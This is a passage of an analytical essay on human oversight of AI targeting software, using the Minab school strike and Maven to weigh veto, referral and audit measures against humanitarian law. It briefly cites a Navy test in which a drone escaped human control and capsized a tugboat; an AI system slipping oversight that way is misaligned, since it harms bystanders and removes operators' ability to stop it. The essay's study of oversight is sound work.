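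By this account, people had misclassified the school years earlier, and Maven carried their mistake forward rather than finding the site itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. The headline of NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* goes further than the officials did, since they blamed old intelligence, haste and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

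According to officials, some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the Los Angeles Times says it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some staff relied on the software for a check it wasn't doing. A measure of authority shift that assigns every step to either people or software would miss this, because neither was checking whether the record was still accurate.

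It is also unclear what a more careful officer would have seen. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings in 2018. But NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school. Images from about 2019 should have shown these features, so the officials may have used older or poorer images, or failed to recognise what they saw. If the images didn't show a school, an officer could have opened the source file, studied it for ten minutes and still approved the target.

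A UN fact-finding mission gives a somewhat different account. It found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be compatible with an outdated classification, but a report of a commander's presence would have given reviewers something new to check. The mission also concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact. The White House and State Department reject the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

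None of these accounts gives the number of recommendations people refused before the war began. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days can't provide a veto rate because it excludes recommendations that didn't lead to strikes. Staff could have reached that total by approving almost all of 13,100 recommendations, or by reviewing 26,000, half of which were refused or lapsed.

There is slightly more evidence on referrals. In recent years, specialists in reducing civilian harm had routinely reviewed planned strikes, though no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts then reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. Officials attributed the lack of review to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. If planners had set aside ten 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, ten specialists could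 have spent a total of 72 person-minutes on each target, and one specialist could have spent about seven. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Cases that the software flags to a person are escalations, but the article doesn't give the number of escalations or of targets re-examined.

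The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even harder to establish. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets in the Iran campaign using built-in AI technology, but the officials' published accounts of Minab describe Maven as a whole, not Claude's contribution to the recommendation. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon is replacing Anthropic's models in classified work, so a later change in Maven's veto rate might result from a new model rather than a change in the operators' behavior.

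Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision about the school. This is his opinion rather than a finding of the inquiry. He may well be right, but we can't learn from his statement what that person looked at or whether they had any reason to doubt the label. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point about AI-supported decisions in general.

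The inquiry might eventually answer these questions. Officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. But according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth have told staff that they plan to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

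### Missing records

Some records of AI use in strikes may never have existed. The US has said it could not determine whether it had used AI in certain strikes in Iraq in 2024. Yet in February of that year, a Central Command official told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military evidently knew that AI was helping with its strikes, but it couldn't always tell whether a particular strike had used it.

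Not knowing which strikes began with a software recommendation is a more serious problem than not having a count of refusals. Without that information, a headquarters can't calculate a veto rate or an escalation rate, or tell whether software is doing a larger share of the search for targets. Investigators also can't compare civilian deaths from strikes that used AI with those from strikes that didn't.

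The people who investigate reported civilian deaths are among the few who can discover that an approved target was wrong. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed work on civilian harm in May 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that cuts of roughly 90% across a number of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had left fewer than 20 staff. With so few people to look for mistakes, a fall in the number of known wrong strikes could easily mean only that fewer were discovered.

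Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew the confidence threshold for a type of vehicle could try to disguise vehicles so that they scored below it. But totals for a finished campaign, such as 40,000 recommendations and 3,000 refusals, would reveal very little that an enemy could use. Fear of embarrassment may do more to discourage publication, because critics could take a low veto rate as proof of rubber-stamping and a high one as proof that the software is bad.

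## Do the measures meet humanitarian law and the rules of engagement?

Whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on what the people behind it knew, what they did to check that information, and how much civilian harm they expected. A lawyer couldn't determine this from the number of recommendations a headquarters' officers had refused. Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not.

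### What Additional Protocol I requires

Article 51 contains the proportionality rule, and Article 57 sets out what people must do before and during an attack. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. This wording can cover the staff who prepare a target file as well as the commander who signs it. "Feasible" usually means practicable given the military and other circumstances at the time, so a crew under rocket fire may check less than a staff with a week to plan.

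People must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty doesn't restrict this duty to planners, so it also applies to a pilot who sees a bus stop next to the truck.

Under Article 36, states must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

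States outside the treaty must still obey customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that the Article 51 and 57 duties described here bind every state as custom. The Pentagon's law of war manual includes proportionality and feasible precautions, though the US disputes some of the treaty's wording. It is less settled whether custom requires weapons reviews. DiNapoli (2026) reports in *The End of the Loop* that the US conducts them as policy but sees no legal obligation to review new means and methods of warfare.

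| Duty | Article | Binds states outside the treaty? | Nearest measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | 57 | Yes | Veto rate | Whether anyone checked this target |
| Minimise civilian harm | 57 | Yes | Share of strikes in which staff changed the weapon or timing | Whether a safer option existed |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | 51 and 57 | Yes | Referral rate | Whether the expected harm was excessive |
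| Cancel or suspend if facts change | 57 | Yes | Strikes stopped after approval | How often the facts changed |
| Review new weapons | 36 | Disputed | Veto and escalation rates in trials | Whether the software counts as a weapon, means or method |

### Evidence about a system and duties in each attack

A commander can't personally check every source behind a target. The law allows commanders to rely on analysts, databases and software if this is reasonable given what they know at the time. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the question for an inquiry into the Minab school strike: "Was it reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence". Corn would ask the same about any AI system involved.

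The answer depends partly on how reliable the system had been, which no single case can show. Suppose an audit in March finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong but operators refuse only 0.5%. A commander who reads the audit and still approves strikes in April based on the software's label will struggle to defend that reliance. A legal adviser could use the same audit to insist on a second source, and an investigator could use it to establish who knew about the problem.

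Commanders also have duties beyond single attacks. Articles 86 and 87 require them to act to prevent breaches by their subordinates, and they may be responsible for a breach if they had information that should have alerted them to it. A low veto rate alone is probably too ambiguous to count as such information, but it might well count when combined with an audit of approved targets.

The main objection is that the duties to verify, minimise harm and refrain apply to each attack. Suppose officers looked at the original video before 882 of 900 strikes. That 98% rate would be no defence for the other 18 strikes. It would not prove them unlawful either, because some of the targets may have been launchers that were already firing, with no time for a further check. An investigator would have to review the files on those 18 strikes to determine whether each was lawful.

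A high success rate doesn't make individual checks unnecessary, though defenders of the measures might argue that it does. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations are correct and all ten errors are among the 40 trucks near villages, the software is right 99% of the time overall but only 75% of the time for these trucks. A commander who relies on the 99% figure for one of these trucks is using the wrong number. Even with the correct figure, the commander would still have a duty to verify the target, and a check is feasible if a drone could take another look in five minutes and the truck isn't about to fire or leave. The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't give a percentage at which doubt begins.

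Despite these criticisms, the measures have some legal value. The rates come from a log of individual cases, so a requirement to report them can force a unit to keep the files that a lawyer needs. This doesn't work if the unit keeps only totals, or if it records the officer's click but not what the officer saw. Images and confidence scores may change after a strike, so the file has to preserve the display as it was when the officer approved the target.

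An officer with 20 seconds per target might argue that no further precautions were feasible. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time, and the difference matters legally here. If a quota created the rush, the officer may have done everything feasible while the planners who set the pace did not, because they also had to take precautions and could have sent the officer fewer targets.

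The duty to cancel needs a separate count of strikes stopped after approval, which are still vetoes but are left out of a rate calculated at the operator's stage. Suppose a unit stops 12 of 900 approved strikes. That looks careful if civilians unexpectedly appeared near the target in 14 cases, but alarming if they appeared in 120, although not every such appearance makes a strike disproportionate. If nobody watches targets after approval, the unit may record no changes, and if it cancelled no strikes, it would appear to have had no reason to cancel any.

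Good records can also expose commanders to blame, which may tempt headquarters not to keep them. Not keeping them would weaken the headquarters' legal position, since a force that never compares its casualty estimates with the actual casualties from its strikes can hardly claim to be taking constant care. Still, the treaty doesn't expressly require armies to calculate error rates, and a lawyer for the headquarters could argue that other forms of supervision were enough.

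### Forty required referrals

Compliance with rules of engagement is easier to test with numbers, because the rules already assign decisions to levels of command. If the rules require a general's approval for any strike with an expected civilian death, an inspector can list the cases that met this condition and count how many of those cases operators referred to a general.

Suppose operators review 920 recommendations in each of two months. Forty require referral each time.

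| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that required referral | 40 | 40 |
| Required cases that operators referred | 34 | 40 |
| Cases that operators referred by choice | 26 | 20 |
| All referrals | 60 | 60 |
| Overall referral rate | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Compliance with required referral | 85% | 100% |

In March, operators ignored the rule in six cases but voluntarily referred more cases, so the overall referral rate was the same in both months. A unit should report required and voluntary referrals separately.

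It should also report what happened in the six cases. If operators refused two of the recommendations and approved four, they authorised four strikes that only the general could authorise. Each unauthorised strike is a serious breach of orders, so a compliance rate of 85% is less tolerable here than it might be for filling in forms.

Software could make every required referral automatic, which would bring recorded compliance to 100%. But the list of required cases depends on casualty estimates, which may be wrong. If independent analysts find another 25 cases in which the software wrongly estimated zero deaths, and operators referred none of them, the March figure falls to 34 of 65, or 52%. An inspector should also check whether suspiciously many estimates fall just below the limit, since staff who want to avoid a referral have a reason to choose a low estimate.

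A headquarters could also raise its compliance rate by loosening the rules. If it raised the limit from zero expected deaths to five, perhaps only eight of the 40 cases would still require referral. If operators had referred all eight, compliance would be 100% without any change in their behaviour. The threshold for higher approval was reportedly 30 civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it was zero in some later operations. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has criticised "stupid rules of engagement". A report on compliance should therefore state the limit in force and any change to it.

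Full compliance with these measures doesn't make a strike lawful. A general can approve a disproportionate attack after a correct referral. Conversely, one of the four strikes ordered without authority may still have complied with humanitarian law.

### Do numbers distort proportionality?

Some legal scholars argue that casualty estimates and limits distort the judgment they are supposed to help. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so no formula can establish when harm is excessive. The legal test is instead what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and the ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows a "fairly broad margin of judgement".

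These scholars trace the problem back well before AI. In Vietnam, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on enemy presence and government control, but much of the input was subjective and some of it was manipulated. Concentrating on what can be measured and treating everything else as unimportant became known as the McNamara fallacy, after the defence secretary of the time. American forces later developed software to estimate civilian deaths, and they set casualty limits that determined who had to approve a strike. The international law scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll see in this history a tendency to treat targeting as an optimisation problem, with civilian harm as the cost and military advantage as the benefit. Decision-support systems can apply the same approach to many more targets and leave less time to question it.

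Suppose the software estimates that a strike will kill four civilians, and the limit for a commander's own approval is five. The estimate may leave out a secondary explosion, or what happens to patients if the blast cuts power to a clinic. Even after hearing about the clinic, the commander may stay close to four because it was the first number they saw. They may also treat the legal question as settled because four is below five. But Article 57 requires feasible precautions, so somebody should first have asked whether a smaller weapon or an hour's delay would reduce the expected deaths to zero. Proportionality concerns the harm that remains after those precautions. Staff who approve enough strikes in this way may start to see four deaths as normal.

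This is a strong argument against using a casualty limit as a legal verdict, but a weaker one against using it to trigger a referral, which was the purpose of the American limits. Without an estimate, a hurried commander might not think about civilian deaths at all. Much of the evidence on over-reliance also comes from other fields, such as a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. The scholars who raise the objection want armies to compare expected harm with actual harm after each strike, which also requires quantifying harm.

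The objection applies less directly to veto and escalation rates, because an officer doesn't need to see them while judging a target. They could still have a similar effect on a headquarters. A commander who sees that operators refuse 9% of recommendations may assume that somebody has considered proportionality, even though all the refusals may have been for duplicate targets or vehicles that had moved. A quota would affect the officer's own judgment by giving them a reason to refuse or approve that has nothing to do with the people near the target.

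### DiNapoli's case for meaningful human control

DiNapoli, a US Army major and lawyer, wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control in developing, selecting and engaging targets, and to stop describing its systems by whether there is a "human in the loop". His standard doesn't depend on any fixed number.

He objects partly that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but supervises it if the process is keeping a safe distance. The phrase also sets no standard for what the person does. The Army's C-RAM guns shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and a former operator described the human's role as pressing a button to authorise the engagement. An operator who presses it whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as one who understands the threat.

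DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the whole system. Less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but takes hold of a neighbour's child, whom he knows less well.

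In another of DiNapoli's examples, which is close to decision support, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and writes careful instructions, so she has some influence over the list. But if the developers don't understand how the platform produces its lists, because its design is opaque or they tested it badly, he considers her control an illusion. Refusing three of the ten targets would not change this. A veto rate is therefore some evidence that people can shape outcomes, but little evidence that they understand those outcomes.

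DiNapoli thinks the US already follows this standard in practice through its testing, operators and oversight. American diplomats reject the word "control", but in 2024 they told the UN that the key issue is that machines carry out the intention of commanders and operators. DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that without control. He believes the US has sometimes interpreted the word too narrowly, as manual control, and could help shape its international meaning by accepting it.

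His proposal has the advantage of covering much more targeting software than current policy does. However, he doesn't explain how much testing can make up for an operator who has only 20 seconds. This matters because good test results from one set of conditions can't replace an attentive operator in another. The Air Force target recogniser, for example, failed after a change of sensor.

DiNapoli's definition also does not require that people be able to intervene. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares do, including the ICRC's. He considers the requirement too restrictive because many states already use defensive systems that fire too quickly for people to intervene. Omitting it is reasonable for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds, but for a strike on a truck the omission is hard to reconcile with the duty to cancel an attack when facts change, since somebody or something has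 to be able to stop it. An army that adopts his definition for targeting software should add the requirement.

DiNapoli thinks humans are needed because they can recognise the humanity of the other side. Many other supporters of human control base their case mainly on legal compliance, but he thinks machines may come to assess distinction and proportionality better than people do. In his hypothetical case, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they reach a quieter one, and fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. One block further on, there would have been no civilians. He considers the strike lawful but suggests that a human might have waited.

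The example may not show quite what he intends. The fighters' route was clear, and he mentions no military disadvantage to waiting. If there was none, waiting was a feasible precaution and Article 57 probably required it. The mistake was to stop looking for a safer option once the expected deaths were no longer excessive, and a human officer with a casualty limit could make the same mistake.

### Who gets the blame?

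DiNapoli argues that meaningful human control makes it possible to hold people accountable. If a drone hits a civilian because the commander's description of the target was too broad, the commander is primarily responsible. If the drone mistakes a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the designers and testers. He concedes that responsibility may be hard to establish in practice and that doing so depends on good records.

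A formal veto can put the blame on an operator who had no real chance to use it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision.

DiNapoli illustrates this with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Steering control had shifted to another station on the bridge without the crew realising. The Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to one news investigation, nobody responsible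 for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

The sailors had formal control of the ship, just as a targeting officer has a formal veto. If a strike kills civilians, headquarters could point to the officer's name on the approval and the officer's refusal of three other targets that week. But those refusals show only that the officer could refuse some targets. The files for those three may have included clear video of civilians, while the file for the fatal strike contained only a label and an old photograph. Headquarters could then use the veto rate to blame the officer for missing information that the system never showed them.

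A better log could protect the same officer by showing, for example, that they had 20 seconds, that the source image wouldn't open, or that a superior had overruled their last two refusals. Whether an investigator sees these entries depends on who keeps the log and what it records.

The law partly limits this transfer of blame. The grave breaches in Additional Protocol I generally require a wilful act, so an officer who reasonably believed a false label wouldn't normally be guilty of a war crime. The state remains responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. But an army can discipline an officer or end their career without a criminal conviction, and blaming an individual may reduce the pressure to fix the software or withdraw a quota.

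The veto is still needed because somebody has to be able to stop an obviously unlawful strike. An officer who had the time, evidence and authority to stop one should answer for approving it. The objection is to holding officers responsible when they didn't have that choice.

### American policy

In 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". He added that AI wasn't making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

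Hegseth's statement concerns who has the formal right to decide, not whether that person verified the target. Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. The official's statement is also correct but incomplete. Software can't be punished, but the statement names only the operator and not the people who selected, tested and configured the system, so it does little to prevent the displacement of blame that Elish describes.

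The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which is still in force, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but expressly excludes systems that aren't weapons. DiNapoli illustrates the effect of this exclusion with three technologies that the Army tested in 2020. TITAN combines data from different sources, Prometheus uses the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches the targets with weapons. Together they cover most of the work that leads up to a strike. But Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, has pointed out that none of them is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply to them. They would probably not receive a formal weapons review either.

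One could argue that software that recommends targets is a new "method of warfare" under Article 36, because it changes how an army chooses its targets. A review would then have to consider how people use the software, and trials with operators would be useful evidence. But the US doesn't accept a duty to review methods, and a state that does could still dispute whether a list of recommendations is a method of warfare.

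The directive is also fairly easy to change. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the two armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that officials can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the executive branch can also waive or reinterpret it.

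The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This is one of several changes proposed in Congress, and it would close part of the gap that DiNapoli identifies.

A separate bill, Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system. It also calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", an officer who approves every attack by pressing a button might satisfy the requirement. Naming the responsible operator would help investigators,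 but it could also worsen the problem of operators being blamed for attacks they lacked the time or information to refuse.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence would be exempt. This requirement is much closer to the Article 57 duty than a count of refusals, because it requires a check on each target. It would also be easy to audit. If commanders used a non-AI source for 950 of 1,000 targets, compliance would be 95%. But a non-AI source can still be wrong. In Minab, an old database entry made by people would have confirmed the mistake, so the second source should also be recent and independent of the first.

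According to Oliverio, witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The University of Massachusetts Boston witness, the ethicist Joe Chapa, wrote the 2024 essay "Please Stop Saying 'Human-In-The-Loop'", which DiNapoli draws on. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or a software supplier, so the hearing challenged official claims rather than giving an inside account of how officers approve strikes. The commission is a forum for House members and can't amend the defence bill.

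Just Security also argues that oversight may become a formality if operators increasingly defer to AI and lose the expertise and confidence to evaluate it. Training would then need to accompany a law that requires an operator's approval, or few operators may eventually be able to give informed approval.

### The EU, the Red Cross and the UN

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under the exemption, an EU army could let one officer approve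 a match for a strike without breaching the Act, though it would still have to follow humanitarian law and its own national rules. The legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

The ICRC takes a stricter position than the US. In 2018 Kathleen Lawand, then head of its arms unit, said that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans". The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It has also questioned whether human control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks a target. This challenges DiNapoli's idea that more involvement in one role can compensate for less in another, and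 Santoro's preference for control by design.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the ICRC's legal concern as the difficulty of predicting and limiting what autonomous weapons will do. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. An officer who approves a recommendation knows the proposed target, so this concern is less serious for decision support, although the officer may still not know why the software recommended it.

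UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before a review conference in November 2026, its group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding. Drafts from the talks call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term most campaigners prefer. Like "appropriate" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" allows for the difference between missile defence and a planned strike, but it sets no threshold for an inspector to apply.

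The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee the month before.

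Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three states could block a proposal again in 2028.

Even a binding agreement might not affect most of the software that armies now use to find targets. Unless the experts widen the scope of the talks, the agreement would cover a drone that selects and attacks a truck, but not a program that recommends the truck to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve the strike.

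## What would a better test of human control include?

An officer with 20 seconds to approve a strike can usually refuse it, but a test of human control has to find out whether the officer is in a position to use that power well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk and set out four conditions for its effectiveness. People can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they can carry out the action (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

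Sterz and colleagues list things that help or hinder each condition, such as training and time pressure, rather than ways to measure it. An inspector could match the conditions to observations like these:

| Condition | In the case of the truck | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A refusal stops the strike | Share of refusals that take effect in drills, and how quickly |
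| Epistemic access | The officer can find out that the truck carries drainpipes | Share of known errors that officers refuse when the evidence is in the file |
| Self-control | The officer is alert enough to act on what they see | The same share in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The officer wants to stop wrong strikes | Whether that share falls when superiors set a quota |

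An inspector shouldn't average the results, because even an alert and well-informed officer can't stop anything with a disconnected button. Sterz and colleagues call such buttons "pseudo-options", a term they also apply to workplaces that ignore a person's actions by default. A drill can expose pseudo-options and should also time the response. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

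Officers may partly sense when they lack power. In a drone-crash scenario in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those with one. A questionnaire might therefore be an easy way to decide where to run drills, but it can't replace them.

The six NATO dimensions that Boardman and McNeish describe cover power and knowledge in more detail, but none concerns whether the person is exhausted or wants to catch mistakes. Intentions are the hardest condition to test because nobody can observe them directly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. An officer whose superiors set a quota for approved targets has a similar conflict, and a trial could compare how often the same officer refuses targets with and without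 the quota.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, an officer who lacks any of the three isn't in control of the strike, and it would be unfair to blame the officer for it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because that depends on the setting, so an army would have to set its own thresholds.

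### Seeded errors and airport X-rays

The most direct way to test reviewers is to insert wrong recommendations among the ones they review and count how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately shows that it was a test. The share of fake threats that screeners spot is their hit rate, which corresponds to h, the share of wrong recommendations that operators refuse.

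Many countries require threat image projection. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Earlier studies had found roughly 80% to 90%.

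Tests like these may also make people better at finding targets. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs in luggage are extremely rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked like those in the tests.

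Becker and colleagues' results suggest that seeding an exercise with mislabelled trucks may make operators better at catching mislabelled trucks but do little for mislabelled buildings. They also suggest that operators will probably catch a larger share of errors in an exercise that contains many of them than in real operations, where errors are rarer. The exercise should therefore contain errors about as often as the software makes them.

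Seeded errors make the veto rate much more informative because they let testers estimate h, the share of wrong recommendations that operators refuse. Testers can then use the earlier equation to estimate p, the share of all recommendations that are wrong. To measure f, the share of right recommendations that operators refuse, they also need to insert recommendations they know are right. If h is 60%, f is 2% and the veto rate is 7.8%, then p is 10%. With the same f and veto rate, p would be 12% if h were 50%, and 8.5% if h were 70%. To estimate an h of 60% to within five percentage points either way, testers need about 370 seeded errors.

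It takes fewer seeded errors to show that a unit meets a high standard. If operators missed 5% of errors, their chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. So if they catch all 59, testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If they miss one, testers need 93 seeded errors in total to reach the same conclusion. The airport's screeners fell well short of this standard, since they caught 88% and missed 12%. The result also applies only to errors like the ones in the test, so a test using only trucks would not show how well operators catch errors involving buildings.

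### Checks on real recommendations

Other checks use the recommendations that operators receive anyway. On a random sample of cases, the software could hide its recommendation until the operator has recorded what they think the object is. People often still defer to the software after making their own judgment, but the record makes this visible. Suppose an operator judges first in 46 of 920 cases and initially disagrees with the software in eight. If they then approve the software's recommendation in seven of those eight, an inspector should ask what in the file changed their mind. The inspector can do this without knowing what the objects actually were.

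Review time is useful mainly when compared with the difficulty of the case. An operator who spends 20 seconds on a tank in open desert and four minutes on a truck beside a house is adjusting their effort, while one who spends 40 seconds on everything probably isn't. Somebody other than the operator has to rate the difficulty. Riz à Porta and colleagues used a year of airport records to calculate one kind of difficulty, the share of appearances in which screeners missed each fake threat. An army could calculate this too by planting the same errors in several exercises.

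Officers should give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding when they can't explain themselves well. A form that takes two minutes for a refusal and one click for an approval would likewise encourage approvals. It would be better to ask officers the same question in both cases, such as which image or report settled the matter. An auditor could then check whether that image or report supports the decision.

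The most valuable of these checks is probably an independent audit of approvals, in which analysts re-examine a random sample, ideally without seeing the software's label or the officer's decision. Suppose they check 200 of the careful operator's 922 approvals and all 78 refusals, and find that nine of the 200 approvals were wrong and 60 of the refusals were correct. The nine errors suggest about 41 wrong approvals in total. Adding the 60 correct refusals gives about 101 wrong recommendations, so p is about 10% and h about 59%. The other 18 refusals were of right recommendations, so f is 2%.

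The auditors can therefore estimate all three unknowns without seeding any errors, provided that they can establish what the targets were. With nine wrong approvals out of 200, the true share of wrong approvals could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and h could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Several months of audits would narrow these ranges.

Auditors can make mistakes too, so a unit should also compare approvals with what its strikes hit. This comparison covers only targets that forces struck, and it depends on somebody collecting the results. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon inspector general's May 2026 review found that funding had ended for a platform to manage civilian harm data and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes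 to the wrongful targeting of civilians. To determine this, every strike file would at least have to record whether software proposed the target.

### Would the checks work in a war?

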